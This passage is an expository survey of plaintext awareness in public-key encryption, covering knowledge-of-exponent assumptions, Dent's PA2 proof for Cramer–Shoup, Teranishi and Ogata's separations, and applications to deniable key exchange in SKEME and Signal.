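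Suppose this algorithm had an extractor. If the extractor finds c with g^c = C, then a = c − 1. In the example, c would be 4 and a would be 3. If it instead finds c with (g^a)^c = C, then a(c − 1) = 1 modulo the order of the group, so a is the inverse of c − 1. In the example, c would be 5, and the inverse of 4 modulo 11 is again 3. Anyone given g and g^a could choose b, compute the other two inputs, and run the extractor to find a, which would solve the discrete logarithm problem. If that problem is hard, no such extractor exists and KEA2 is false.

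The condition is necessary. If discrete logarithms were easy to compute, an extractor could ignore the algorithm's coins and compute c directly from C, so KEA2 would be true. DHK would be true for the same reason, even though Damgård's scheme would no longer keep messages secret.

Bellare and Palacio were surprised that nobody had noticed the problem earlier. They proposed a replacement, KEA3, in which the extractor has to output two exponents, c1 and c2, such that

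C = g^c1·(g^a)^c2.

This accounts for the combined method, and the algorithm above is the case c1 = c2 = 1. With KEA3 and a small repair to the protocol, they recovered Hada and Tanaka's result.

The algorithm that refuted KEA2 knew how it had made C, because it had multiplied two of its inputs. KEA2 failed because it required the algorithm to know a different description of C, one that nobody could compute. A definition of knowledge by extraction has to specify what the extractor should output, and the wrong choice can make an algorithm look ignorant even when it is clear what the algorithm did.

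### Reasons to believe DHK

Bellare and Palacio found no weakness in Damgård's own assumption, DHK, and showed, using a proof by Shai Halevi, that KEA3 implies it. Given g and g^b, one can choose a, compute the two remaining inputs for KEA3, and run its extractor to get c1 and c2. The exponent required by DHK is then c1 + a·c2.

The lack of a refutation is weak evidence, though. KEA2 survived for about six years, and then one multiplication was enough to defeat it.

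Dent gave better evidence by proving that DHK holds in the generic group model. In this model, an algorithm is given only labels for group elements, not the numbers that represent them, and must query an oracle to multiply two elements. If it starts with g and g^a, every element it can compute has an exponent of the form s + ta, and s and t can be worked out from its list of queries.

Suppose it outputs B with exponent s + ta and W with exponent u + va. The pair is valid if W = B^a, which means that

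u + va = sa + ta²

modulo the order of the group. If t = 0, u = 0 and v = s, this is true for every a. Otherwise it is true for at most two values of a, and the chance that the secret a is one of them is negligible. So B is g^s, and the extractor can read s off the list. The same calculation for KEA2 would have exposed its mistake, since it leads to exactly the combinations in KEA3.

But this proof uses an oracle whose queries the extractor can read, as in 1994. A real group element is a number, and a program can do more with a number than multiply it by other group elements. For example, it can square a random number to get an element B without having an exponent for it. To make a valid pair, it would then need B^a, and computing B^a from g, g^a and B is the Diffie–Hellman problem. If that problem were easy in some group where discrete logarithms were hard, DHK would be false there, because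 this program would make valid pairs and any extractor for it would compute discrete logarithms. So DHK is more than the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard.

Critics object that DHK assumes one can always "reverse engineer" an adversary, however obscure its program is. Bellare and Palacio accept this criticism and note that their work on KEA2 doesn't address it. One can reply that DHK asserts only that an extractor exists, so nobody has to carry out the reverse engineering. That makes the assumption easier to believe, but less useful for finding out what a particular program knows.

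Myers and colleagues defend DHK by comparing it with the random oracle model, which they consider a stronger assumption. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2000), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real hash function replaces it. Cryptographers still use random oracles routinely, so it would be odd to reject DHK as too risky. This is a fair argument about security, but the comparison is less favourable to DHK as an account of knowledge, because the random-oracle proofs at least include an explicit extractor.

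Cryptographers have since used knowledge-of-exponent assumptions mostly to build SNARKs, which are very short proofs that someone knows a solution to a problem. The digital currency Zcash was using SNARKs by 2019. A SNARK needs an extractor by definition, so its designers can't easily avoid such assumptions.

DHK is no longer needed for its original purpose, proving that Damgård's scheme is IND-CCA1 secure. According to *Hybrid Damgård Is CCA1-Secure* (2008), Kristian Gjøsteen proved in 2006 that a generalisation of the scheme is IND-CCA1 secure under a strong but conventional assumption, and Helger Lipmaa later simplified the proof. But IND-CCA1 security doesn't require whoever creates a ciphertext to know its plaintext, so the claim that Damgård's scheme is plaintext aware still depends on DHK.

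## The 2006 proof that Cramer–Shoup encryption is plaintext aware

Bellare and Palacio could not prove that any scheme was PA2, but they thought the Cramer–Shoup scheme probably was. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup had published it in 1998 and proved that it is IND-CCA2 secure without random oracles. At Eurocrypt 2006, Dent proved that it is also PA2, for messages of a fixed length and under the DHK assumption.

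### The Cramer–Shoup scheme

Dent used a hybrid version of the scheme, in which the public-key part only delivers a key for a faster symmetric cipher. The receiver has four secret exponents, w, x, y and z, and publishes W = g^w, X = g^x, Y = g^y and Z = g^z. To encrypt a message, the sender does the following:

1. Pick a random exponent u and compute c1 = g^u and c2 = W^u.
2. Hash the pair (c1, c2) with an ordinary hash function to get a number v.
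3. Compute c3 = X^u·Y^(uv).
4. Derive a symmetric key from c1 and Z^u, encrypt the message with it, and add an authentication code, which exposes any later change to the encrypted message.

The ciphertext consists of a header, (c1, c2, c3), and the encrypted message with its code. The receiver recomputes v and checks that c2 = c1^w and c3 = c1^(x + yv). If both checks succeed, the receiver computes c1^z, which equals Z^u, and derives the same symmetric key.

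For example, work modulo 23 with g = 2 again, and let w, x, y and z be 3, 6, 2 and 5. The public values are then 8, 18, 4 and 9. If u = 4 and the hash is v = 2, the header is (16, 2, 13), where the last entry is 18^4·4^8 = 13. The receiver checks that 16^3 = 2 and 16^10 = 13, then computes 16^5 = 6, the same value the sender gets from 9^4.

The first two numbers work as they do in Damgård's scheme. The third stops people from reusing someone else's header. Suppose an attacker intercepts (16, 2, 13) without knowing the exponent 4. The attacker can multiply 16 by g and 2 by W to get (9, 16), a valid pair whose exponent, 5, the attacker doesn't know either. DHK covers only algorithms that start with just g and W, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has also received a valid pair from someone else.

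But the attacker also needs a matching c3. If v were still 2, multiplying 13 by X·Y^2 would produce one. But the new pair has a different hash, say 7, and to adjust c3 for it, the attacker would need Y^4, which is available only as part of the product X^4·Y^8.

### Coins fixed in advance and coins drawn later

Turning this intuition into a proof is harder, because outside ciphertexts also make the creator unpredictable. In the PA1 game, the extractor has all the creator's coins from the start. Suppose a creator submits a ciphertext and then uses its next coin to decide whether to output the first or the last bit of the answer. A PA1 extractor can read that coin, so it needs to get only one bit right.

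In the PA2 game, the creator could instead wait for the next outside ciphertext, hash it to one bit, and use that bit to decide. The extractor can't predict the bit, because the ciphertext doesn't exist yet and will depend on random coins that the extractor is never given.

Dent separated this problem from the rest of PA2 by defining PA1+, which is the same as PA1 except that the creator can draw fresh random bits while it runs. Whenever the creator submits a ciphertext, the extractor gets the bits drawn so far, but not those the creator will draw later.

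Birkett and Dent compare the difference to cheating in the square-root protocol, where the prover sends a number y and the verifier asks for a root of either y or xy. Suppose the prover falsely claims that x has a square root. A prover who sees the verifier's coin flips in advance can still pass. If the verifier will ask for a root of y, the prover picks r and sends r^2. If the verifier will ask for a root of xy, the prover sends r^2/x, so that xy = r^2. But if the verifier flips the coin after receiving y, the prover passes only half the time, and passes 20 rounds about one time in a million. The cheating prover corresponds to the extractor and the verifier to the creator.

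Computer scientists usually treat a program that reads random bits from a prepared tape as equivalent to one that generates them as it runs. Birkett and Dent point out that the two models give different definitions of plaintext awareness.

They also proved that every scheme that is PA2 and IND-CPA secure is PA1+. A creator with an encryption oracle can make its own random bits by hashing encryptions of 0. The PA1+ extractor is given the bits and has to produce ciphertexts that hash to them, so it encrypts 0 repeatedly until the hash matches. Each attempt fails with probability at most 2/3 for large enough keys, so 128 attempts all fail with probability at most about 3 × 10^(-23).

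### Ciphertexts that look like noise

Dent's other tool is simulatable encryption. A scheme is simulatable if there are two efficient algorithms, here called Sim and Sim^(-1), with these properties:

- Sim takes the public key and a random string r, and outputs something in the format of a ciphertext. No efficient attacker can distinguish it from a real ciphertext, even with a decryption oracle for everything else.
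- Sim^(-1) takes a ciphertext C and outputs a string r for which Sim(r) = C. If C came from Sim, this string looks random.

A simulated ciphertext doesn't have to contain a message. For Cramer–Shoup, the simulated header is three random group elements, which have a negligible chance of passing both of the receiver's checks.

Dent gives a way to turn r into a random group element without making Sim^(-1) compute discrete logarithms, which it would have to do if Sim treated r as an exponent and output g^r. The method works for groups like the one in the example, where the modulus is twice the size of the group plus one (23 = 2·11 + 1). Sim cuts r into long pieces, reads each as a number, and takes its remainder modulo 23. It outputs the first remainder that belongs to the group. If the remainders are 5, 20 and 13, it outputs 13, because 5 and 20 are not powers of 2 modulo 23.

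To go back from 13, Sim^(-1) flips a coin. On heads, it writes a long random number with remainder 13 and fills the other pieces with random bits. On tails, it writes a number whose remainder is outside the group and flips again. This gives the right distribution because about half of all remainders belong to the group. With 128 pieces, Sim^(-1) fails about once in 2^128 attempts.

Most of Dent's proof that nobody can recognise simulated headers comes from Cramer and Shoup's own security proof. Dent's proof assumes that nobody can distinguish g^(xy) from a random group element when given g^x and g^y, and that nobody can find a second input with the same hash as a given random input. To encrypt the message and compute its authentication code, Dent used standard methods whose output looks random if the underlying block cipher's output does.

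The messages need a fixed length because a ciphertext usually reveals roughly how long its message is. Birkett and Dent showed in *Relations Among Notions of Plaintext Awareness* (2008) that some limit on length is unavoidable. Suppose a scheme accepts messages of any length. The plaintext creator encrypts a random message and keeps the ciphertext, C. It then responds to the ciphertext creator's requests with a short message for each 0 in C and a long one for each 1. The ciphertext creator recovers C from the lengths of the ciphertexts it receives and submits C for decryption.

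C didn't come from the encryption oracle, so it isn't on the list of forbidden ciphertexts and the extractor has to decrypt it. The ciphertext creator can detect a wrong answer by sending it to the plaintext creator, which replies with a long message if the answer is right and a short one if it is wrong. But anyone who intercepted C could make up the other inputs and run the extractor on it, so the scheme would not even be one-way.

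### How the two tools give PA2

Suppose a scheme is simulatable and PA1+, and let A be any PA2 ciphertext creator. Dent builds a PA1+ creator B that runs A. When A queries for an outside ciphertext, B draws a random string r and returns the simulated ciphertext Sim(r). Since the scheme is PA1+, B has an extractor B\*.

The extractor A\* for the original creator uses B\* as a subroutine. B\* takes a list of random strings, but A\* has a list of ciphertexts. So A\* applies Sim^(-1) to each ciphertext, gives the results to B\*, and returns whatever B\* outputs.

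To show that this works, Birkett and Dent start with the fake game, in which A\* answers the decryption queries, and change it step by step into the real one (Dent's 2006 proof goes in the opposite direction):

1. Replace the outside ciphertexts with simulated ones. A behaves almost the same, because the scheme is simulatable.
2. Give B\* the original random strings instead of the ones that Sim^(-1) reconstructs. Nobody can tell these apart either.
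3. Replace B\*'s answers with true decryptions. This makes no noticeable difference, because the scheme is PA1+.
4. Replace the simulated ciphertexts with real ones again. Decryption now uses the secret key, so this step works only because simulated ciphertexts look real even to someone with a decryption oracle.

The construction of A\* doesn't involve the plaintext creator, so the same extractor works for every plaintext creator, as PA2 requires. Other people's ciphertexts are no more useful than random bits to someone without the secret key.

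The attack on the header (16, 2, 13) shows this. A simulated outside header might be (16, 18, 3). Multiplying its first two numbers by 2 and 8 now gives (9, 6). This pair is invalid because 9^3 is 16, not 6, so an extractor can safely reject it.

### Extracting exponents without knowing the later coins

The remaining step is to show that Cramer–Shoup is PA1+. An extractor for the header is enough, because anyone with the symmetric key can decrypt the rest. This extractor works like the one for Damgård's scheme. It runs the DHK extractor on (c1, c2) to get an exponent u, uses u to check all three numbers in the header, and derives the symmetric key from c1 and Z^u.

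As in the proof for Damgård's scheme, public values that don't appear in DHK count as extra coins. The extractor gets suitable coins for X, Y and Z by running the group's Sim^(-1) on each.

The DHK extractor also needs all the coins in advance, including bits that a PA1+ creator hasn't drawn yet. In 2006, Dent argued that providing the bits drawn so far was enough, because the DHK extractor has to find the correct exponent, not just one the creator can't distinguish from it. Birkett and Dent later decided that this didn't deal with the problem properly.

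In their version, the plaintext extractor guesses the missing coins at random. The guesses will almost certainly be wrong, and the DHK extractor's notes from earlier queries may depend on them. So for each new query, the plaintext extractor deletes the notes, guesses again, and reruns the DHK extractor on every header submitted so far. Each run looks like a normal DHK game, in which the extractor almost never fails. The runs also give consistent answers, because a valid pair has only one exponent and an invalid one always leads to the error symbol.

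This makes the extractor slower. For 2^20 decryption queries, it calls the DHK extractor about 2^39 times. Its error probability also grows, to at most 2^20 times that of the DHK extractor. Both are acceptable in a proof that only distinguishes polynomial from larger running times.

The same method wouldn't turn every PA1 extractor into a PA1+ extractor. PA1 allows wrong answers that nobody can detect, and these answers may depend on the guessed coins. A second run could then contradict an answer the creator had already received.

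### Simulatability already implies IND-CCA2

Dent's proof finally provided a scheme to which Bellare and Palacio could apply their theorem that PA2 and IND-CPA security together imply IND-CCA2 security. But the theorem gave no new information about Cramer–Shoup, which Cramer and Shoup had already proved IND-CCA2 secure. Martijn Stam had also noticed in 2005 that every simulatable scheme is IND-CCA2 secure.

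If the challenge ciphertext in the IND-CCA2 game is replaced with a simulated one, the attacker can't notice the change, even with its decryption oracle. The simulated ciphertext doesn't depend on either of the attacker's two messages, so the attacker can only guess which one the challenger chose.

Dent's method of proving PA2 therefore requires a proof of IND-CCA2 security. Dent accepted that the result was of little use for proving schemes secure and presented it as evidence that PA2 schemes exist.

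Birkett and Dent reply that plaintext awareness is interesting in itself. They argue that it helps explain why some schemes are IND-CCA2 secure, and they point to protocols that require plaintext awareness.

Plaintext awareness explains less about Cramer–Shoup's security than it seems to, because the scheme's IND-CCA2 proof doesn't use DHK. If DHK were false, the proof of plaintext awareness would fail, but the IND-CCA2 proof would still hold. So the scheme's security can't depend on attackers knowing their plaintexts in the sense of PA2. This problem doesn't affect the case for using plaintext awareness in other protocols.

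### Corrections

Dent first posted the paper in August 2005, with a theorem that PA1 and simulatability together imply PA2. In a note on the revised version, Dent withdrew the theorem because of a "subtle, but substantial error" in the proof. The revised proof uses PA1+ instead of PA1, so the error probably concerned the extractor's knowledge of future coins.

The journal paper by Birkett and Dent, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, corrected other mistakes in the 2006 proof besides its treatment of later coins. The argument that Cramer–Shoup is simulatable had a minor flaw. The proof also assumed too little about the group, requiring only that no efficient algorithm could distinguish simulated group elements from random ones. One step uses a hypothetical extractor that finds exponents by brute force, and an algorithm that powerful might be able to distinguish them. The two distributions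 therefore have to be almost identical, and Birkett and Dent showed that they are for the groups cryptographers commonly use.

Their mistaken claim that a single plaintext creator is enough comes from the 2008 paper, which also claimed that the simpler definition was equivalent to PA2 for IND-CPA schemes with fixed-length messages. The counterexample in which decryption ignores an extra bit refutes this too, because that scheme would be IND-CCA2 secure if it were PA2.

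The replacement, which Birkett and Dent call 2PA2, uses only P0 and P1, the two plaintext creators needed to prove IND-CCA2 security. They proved it equivalent to PA2 for schemes whose ciphertexts hide both the content and the length of a message. If such a scheme is IND-CCA2 secure, it is enough to consider a single plaintext creator that always returns the same message. An extractor that worked for this plaintext creator but not for others would reveal something about what the outside ciphertexts contain.

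### Other schemes and other routes

Birkett and Dent call combining PA1+ with simulatability "the only known viable strategy" for proving PA2. Jiang and Wang, in *Plaintext-Awareness of Hybrid Encryption*, and Birkett independently proved that it also works for the Kurosawa–Desmedt scheme, a shorter relative of Cramer–Shoup that derives the symmetric key from the value used as c3 instead of sending that value.

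Birkett's proof covers general versions of both schemes and replaces DHK with a broader assumption called Subset Witness Knowledge. Given a set with a subset that is hard to recognise, the assumption is that anyone who produces a member of the subset must know a witness, a value that proves membership. In the Diffie–Hellman case, the set contains all pairs of group elements, the subset contains the valid pairs (g^u, W^u), and the witness is u. The subset has to be sparse, because if half of all elements belonged to it, anyone could produce a member by guessing, without knowing a witness.

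Later work has made some progress on weakening Dent's conditions. Teranishi and Ogata (2008), in *Relationship between Standard Model Plaintext Awareness and Message Hiding*, study a stricter, statistical form of plaintext awareness, in which even a distinguisher with unlimited computing power can't tell the extractor from real decryption. In the same year, they proved that Cramer–Shoup meets this form of PA2 under a weaker and simpler assumption than simulatability. This improves on Dent's result for the same scheme but doesn't extend PA2 to a new kind of scheme.

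Birkett and Dent wrote in 2013 that all known PA2 schemes belonged to the same family as Cramer–Shoup. They left open whether a general method of proving PA2 could avoid simulatability, and whether anyone can prove even PA1 without an assumption like DHK. Cryptographers have since used plaintext-aware schemes as components of new IND-CCA2 schemes, but no fundamentally different way of proving PA2 seems to have appeared.

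## Schemes that satisfy the definition without anyone knowing the plaintext

PA2 doesn't require the extractor's answers to be correct, as long as nobody can distinguish them from real decryptions. How many wrong answers this permits depends on how good the distinguisher is. Bellare and Palacio defined three strengths of PA2, which differ in how closely the creator's output in the fake game must match its output in the real one:

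- Perfect PA2 requires the two outputs to have exactly the same probability distribution.
- Statistical PA2 allows a negligible difference, so even a distinguisher with unlimited computing time has almost no advantage.
- Computational PA2 requires only that no efficient distinguisher has a noticeable advantage. This is the version described so far.

Perfect PA2 implies statistical PA2, which implies computational PA2. At Asiacrypt 2006, Teranishi and Ogata proved that the statistical form is strictly stronger than the computational one. (Their abstract has the order backwards.) Their proof uses a scheme that is computationally PA2 even though a creator can submit a ciphertext without knowing its plaintext.

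### A ciphertext in the public key

The construction starts with a scheme that is computationally PA2 and IND-CPA secure, such as Cramer–Shoup under its usual assumptions, and changes only the key generation. The new algorithm also encrypts a random message M0, adds the resulting ciphertext C0 to the public key, and deletes M0. Bellare and colleagues had used almost the same trick against the 1998 definition.

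A creator can copy C0 out of the public key, ask for its decryption, and output C0 with the answer. As in the 1998 case, no extractor can find M0. A distinguisher with unlimited time can compute the secret key, decrypt C0 and see that the extractor's answer is wrong, so the scheme isn't statistically PA2.

An efficient distinguisher can't do this. The extractor can therefore return a random message M1, provided it gives the same answer if the creator asks again. If messages are 128 bits long, M1 is correct with probability only 2^(-128). The creator can't check M1 by encrypting it and comparing the result with C0, because encryption uses new coins each time.

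(In the 2006 paper, the creator only outputs C0 and never asks for a decryption. Its output is then the same in both games, so it can't show that the scheme fails any form of PA2. Teranishi and Ogata corrected this in the 2008 journal version.)

To prove that the new scheme is computationally PA2, they need an extractor for every creator A′, including those that also submit other ciphertexts. They build a creator for the original scheme that runs A′. This outer creator gets an encryption of a random message from the encryption oracle and puts it in the public key as C0. If A′ asks for the decryption of C0, the outer creator makes up an answer. It passes on all other queries. Since the original scheme is PA2, the outer creator has an extractor, and the extractor for A′ uses that extractor for every query except C0.

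It remains to show that A′ can't distinguish the made-up message from M0, even with true decryptions of everything else. This follows from IND-CCA2 security, which the original scheme has because it is PA2 and IND-CPA secure.

Damgård's scheme shows why IND-CPA security alone isn't enough here. Suppose C0 is (16, 2, 9), which decrypts to 13, but the extractor returns 7. The creator can then submit (16, 2, 18), which decrypts to 3 (twice 13 modulo 23). If the extractor returns 3, the creator will detect that 3 isn't twice 7. To avoid this, the extractor would have to detect how the two ciphertexts are related and return 14.

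In the modified Cramer–Shoup scheme, the creator doesn't know M0 in the sense used so far, because no efficient modification of the creator could output M0. Only the holder of the secret key could recover it. The scheme still satisfies computational PA2.

### When the distinguisher has the secret key

A wrong answer from the extractor goes undetected because nobody who sees it can decrypt C0. In *Relationship between Two Approaches for Defining the Standard Model PA-ness* (2008), Teranishi and Ogata consider a distinguisher that also has the secret key. It can decrypt each ciphertext and compare the result with the extractor's answer, so it doesn't need unlimited computing time. They show that this makes computational and statistical PA2 equivalent. Both are then also equivalent to a definition like those of the 1990s, in which the extractor must output the true decryption with overwhelming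 probability.

Even perfect PA2 doesn't guarantee a true answer without the secret key. Teranishi and Ogata give a general construction, which is easiest to follow when the underlying scheme doesn't hide anything. In that case, the secret key is a random 128-bit string R, and encryption puts a 0 in front of the message. Decryption removes the 0 from a string that starts with 0 and returns R for any string that starts with 1.

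The extractor picks its own random string R′ and returns it for every string that starts with 1. The public key contains no information about R, so R and R′ look exactly alike to the creator and to any distinguisher without the secret key. The scheme is perfectly PA2, but the extractor's answer to a string starting with 1 is almost certainly wrong.

This example is artificial, because the sender never produces a string that starts with 1. Teranishi and Ogata rule it out by requiring that all secret keys matching the same public key decrypt every string the same way, except with negligible probability. They say that all known schemes meet this condition. For such schemes, statistical PA2 does guarantee the true plaintext.

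In these results, the creator may start with extra information, but only if it is chosen before the challenger generates the keys. Otherwise the information could include a ciphertext someone else had made, and no one-way scheme would satisfy the definition. Putting C0 in the public key also gives the creator such a ciphertext, without breaking this rule.

The same paper also addresses whether a creator that knows each of its plaintexts separately must know them all together. PA0 wasn't enough to show this, because each query needed a new extractor and the running times could grow too large. In Teranishi and Ogata's definition, the extractor also decrypts only one ciphertext, but the creator can use a decryption oracle first. They turn a creator that makes many queries into one that receives a number i, gets true answers to the first i − 1 queries, and outputs the i-th query. Since i is an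 input and not part of the program, there is only one creator, and one extractor works for every i.

### All or nothing

A scheme that sends its messages unencrypted is perfectly PA2 but provides no secrecy. Teranishi and Ogata proved that every PA2 scheme that is one-way is also IND-CPA secure, and therefore IND-CCA2 secure. Such a scheme cannot leak part of the message, although one-wayness alone would allow it.

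The proof shows that if a PA2 scheme leaks anything, somebody can use the leak to decrypt an intercepted ciphertext C. If the scheme isn't IND-CPA secure, some efficient attacker can partly distinguish encryptions of two messages, m0 and m1. For example, it might output 1 for 55% of encryptions of m1 but only 45% of encryptions of m0.

Let the plaintext creator have C. It can't give C directly to the ciphertext creator, because it can only choose messages for the encryption oracle to encrypt. But it can send C one bit at a time:

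1. For a 0, the plaintext creator chooses m0 many times in a row, and for a 1, it chooses m1.
2. The ciphertext creator runs the attacker on each ciphertext it receives and counts how often the output is 1.
3. If the proportion is above 50%, it writes down a 1, and otherwise a 0.
4. When it has all the bits of C, it submits C for decryption.

With 5,000 encryptions per bit, the chance of getting any bit wrong in a 2,000-bit ciphertext is less than one in 30 million. This takes 10 million encryptions, which is acceptable in a proof that only requires polynomial time. (The 2006 proof sets the cutoff at 50% for every attacker. This fails if, say, the attacker outputs 1 for 90% of encryptions of m1 and 80% of encryptions of m0. In the 2008 version, the ciphertext creator first estimates both rates and puts the cutoff halfway between them.)

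The encryption oracle didn't produce C, so the ciphertext creator may submit it for decryption. If the scheme is statistically PA2, the extractor must return the true message. But the fake game doesn't use the secret key, so anyone who intercepts C can run the ciphertext creator, the plaintext creator and the extractor to recover the message. The scheme is therefore not one-way. Birkett adapted this method to prove that PA2 schemes must limit the length of their messages.

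For computational PA2, the proof also has to rule out an extractor that returns a wrong plaintext. Teranishi and Ogata first have the plaintext creator produce C by encrypting a random message, so that it can check the extractor's answer against that message. The ciphertext creator sends the answer to the plaintext creator, which checks it and uses the leak to send back one more bit, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The ciphertext creator then outputs this bit.

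With real decryption the bit is almost always 1. By PA2, the same must hold with the extractor, so the extractor's answers must be right. Suppose a different plaintext creator has an intercepted ciphertext and always reports that the answer is right. The extractor answers before the check and has no access to the plaintext creator's internal state, so it can't distinguish this plaintext creator from the original. It therefore decrypts the intercepted ciphertext too.

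When C0 is in the public key, nobody can perform this check. Key generation has deleted M0, and the plaintext creator never had it.

The proof also depends on having a plaintext creator, which PA1 lacks. Consider Damgård's scheme in a group with a pairing e, like the one used for dual-receiver encryption. Someone who suspects that a ciphertext (g^y, g^(x1·y), U) contains m can check whether

e(g^y, g^x2) = e(g, U/m).

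Both sides equal e(g, g)^(x2·y) if the guess is right. The scheme therefore isn't IND-CPA secure, but it can still be one-way, because checking a guess doesn't help anyone find a random message in a large group. It is still PA1 if DHK1 holds in the group. Teranishi and Ogata show in a similar way that the theorem fails for the random-oracle definition without its separate requirement of IND-CPA security.

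They suggest that their theorem could save work, since anyone who has proved a scheme PA2 would only have to show that it is one-way. So far it has saved little, because the usual proofs of PA2 rely on simulatability, which already implies IND-CCA2 security.

The theorem also doesn't fully replace the one by Bellare and Palacio, because an IND-CPA scheme may not be one-way. If the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", anyone can guess the whole message half the time. To cover such schemes, Teranishi and Ogata replace one-wayness with a weaker condition called non-triviality. It requires that for every efficient algorithm that tries to decrypt, there is an efficient way to produce ciphertexts, almost none of which the algorithm decrypts correctly at least two times in three. Whoever produces these ciphertexts doesn't have to know what they contain. Teranishi and Ogata prove that perfect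 or statistical PA2 together with this condition implies IND-CCA2 security, but they don't prove it for computational PA2.

### Security without the claim to knowledge

A proof of IND-CCA2 security may not need to mention knowledge at all. In *Plaintext-Simulatability*, Fujisaki (2004) argued that plaintext awareness is usually "unnecessarily" strong, because cryptographers use it only to make IND-CCA2 security easier to prove. Fujisaki proposed a weaker property called plaintext simulatability. Teranishi and Ogata describe it as a computational variant of the random-oracle definition of plaintext awareness, related to that definition much as computational PA2 is to statistical PA2.

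Plaintext simulatability still implies IND-CCA2 security, and it covers more schemes than plaintext awareness does. The journal version, Fujisaki's *Plaintext Simulatability* (2006), presents two schemes that are plaintext simulatable but not plaintext aware. One is an efficient random-oracle version of an encryption scheme by Dolev, Dwork and Naor. In the other, the ciphertext is only as long as the message and the random bits together. In 2004, Fujisaki thought plaintext simulatability was probably stronger than IND-CCA2 security, but couldn't prove it.

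The versions of plaintext awareness therefore define two different things. Under the 1994, 1998 and 2003 definitions, the extractor must find the true plaintext, so the creator has the message in the sense that a modified version of the creator could output it. Statistical PA2 guarantees the same for schemes whose public key determines how every string decrypts.

Computational PA2 guarantees only that being told the message wouldn't help the creator. The creator couldn't have worked out the true M0 itself, but if told M0, it couldn't do anything with it that would turn out noticeably differently with a random message. PA0 and PA1 also allow wrong answers that no efficient distinguisher can detect, so they belong with computational PA2.

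A creator that already has the message gains nothing from being told it, but the example with C0 shows that a creator can also gain nothing when it doesn't have the message. The difference doesn't matter for IND-CCA2 security, because a decryption oracle is useless to an attacker in both cases. It does matter if we want to say that whoever made a ciphertext knows what is in it. We can say this for Damgård's scheme and Cramer–Shoup under DHK, because their extractors find the actual exponent and use it to compute the true message. But this follows from the proofs for those schemes, and computational PA2 alone doesn't imply it.

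## Deniable messaging and other uses of plaintext awareness

Fujisaki's complaint that plaintext awareness is stronger than necessary applies only when the goal is IND-CCA2 security. In *Deniable Authentication and Key Exchange* (2006), Di Raimondo, Gennaro and Krawczyk wanted to prove that SKEME, one of the sources of the Internet Key Exchange standard, is deniable. They describe this as possibly the first "natural" application that essentially requires plaintext awareness. The Dolev–Yao result of 2003 had turned out to need only IND-CCA2 security.

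A protocol is deniable if taking part in it leaves no evidence that would convince a third party. Digital signatures aren't deniable, because Bob can show Alice's signed message to a court. A whistleblower might want Bob to be sure who is writing but unable to prove it to anyone else.

### A reply that proves nothing

SKEME is built around a short exchange in which Alice authenticates a message to Bob:

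1. Alice sends the message and a random session number.
2. Bob picks a random key k, encrypts it under Alice's public key and sends the ciphertext.
3. Alice decrypts it and replies with an authentication tag, a checksum of the message and session number that only someone with k can compute.

The tag convinces Bob, because nobody but Alice could have read k. It shouldn't convince anyone else, because Bob has k too and could have computed the tag himself.

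But Bob might send a ciphertext without knowing the key inside, and then Alice's tag could be something that only she could have made. Ostrev's *Deniable encryption, authentication, and key exchange* shows that IND-CCA2 security doesn't prevent this. The counterexample starts with an IND-CCA2 scheme and adds two numbers to the public key, U1 and U2, the images of random secrets u1 and u2 under a one-way function. Ordinary ciphertexts now start with a 0. If decryption receives a 1 followed by U1 and U2, it returns u1 and u2. The modified scheme is still IND-CCA2 secure, since an attacker on the original scheme could have generated u1 and u2 itself.

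Ostrev combines this with a tag whose key has two halves, one used to compute the tag and the other attached to it. Nobody can forge these tags either. But if Bob sends the special ciphertext, Alice's reply contains u2. Suppose the one-way function is cubing modulo 55 and U2 is 17. Alice's reply then contains 8, and anyone can check that 8 cubed leaves remainder 17 when divided by 55. With numbers of realistic size, Bob couldn't have found u2 without Alice, so he has proof that she took part.

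### How Bob could have written the transcript

If the encryption scheme is plaintext aware, Bob must know k. Bob could therefore produce the whole conversation without Alice, whatever program he uses to make his ciphertext:

1. Run Bob's program until it has chosen the message it wants Alice to authenticate, and draw a random session number.
2. Run the program further until it outputs a ciphertext.
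3. Give the ciphertext and the program's coins to its plaintext extractor, which returns k.
4. Compute the tag with k and write it down as Alice's reply.

PA0 is enough for one conversation. For many simultaneous conversations, Ostrev uses PA1 and treats Bob's program and everything Alice does except decryption as a single ciphertext creator that outputs the transcript. The judge who examines the transcript is the distinguisher. The session numbers count as part of the creator's coins, so the extractor receives them in advance, which is harmless because whoever fakes the conversation chooses them anyway.

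PA1 allows the extractor to give wrong answers if no efficient distinguisher can detect them. That is the right standard here because deniability only concerns what a judge can detect. However, if a court can force Alice to hand over her secret key, the judge could decrypt Bob's ciphertext and compare the result with the extractor's answer, so a plausible but wrong key would no longer protect her.

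Deniability also requires more than PA1 provides. A proof of IND-CCA1 security needs only the existence of an extractor, but Alice's defence is that Bob could have run one. In *A Deniability Analysis of Signal's Initial Handshake PQXDH*, Fiedler and Janson repeat Rafael Pass's observation that people must be able to run the faking algorithm in practice, so it can't rewind the adversary or reprogram a random oracle. PA1 doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the extractor, so if Bob's program is obscure enough, Alice can cite a theorem that a faking algorithm exists but may be unable to show the judge one.

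Ostrev also found a gap in the 2006 proof. In the full SKEME protocol, both parties encrypt keys to each other and use the tags to authenticate a Diffie–Hellman exchange, so the analysis has to cover many people's key pairs, but PA1 and PA2 each cover only one key pair. Suppose Alice and Carol both have keys. To apply PA1 to Alice's key, we have to treat everything else, including the generation of Carol's keys, as part of the ciphertext creator. The extractor for Alice's key then receives the coins that determine Carol's secret key. We then can't apply PA1 to Carol's key, because the creator in Carol's game isn't allowed to have her secret key.

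The 2006 proof assumes PA2 to avoid this, but Ostrev doesn't think the assumption helps. Ostrev instead defines a multi-user form of PA1, proves that SKEME is deniable if its encryption has this property, and leaves open whether ordinary PA1 implies the multi-user form. So Dent's proof that Cramer–Shoup is PA2 doesn't by itself give a deniable version of SKEME.

### Signal's handshakes

The messaging app Signal is meant to keep conversations deniable. Until 2023, it set them up with a protocol called X3DH. Alice uploads some public keys to a server, and Bob can later fetch them and start a conversation, even if Alice is offline. Both compute three or four Diffie–Hellman secrets from their keys and hash these secrets into a session key, which Bob uses to encrypt the first message.

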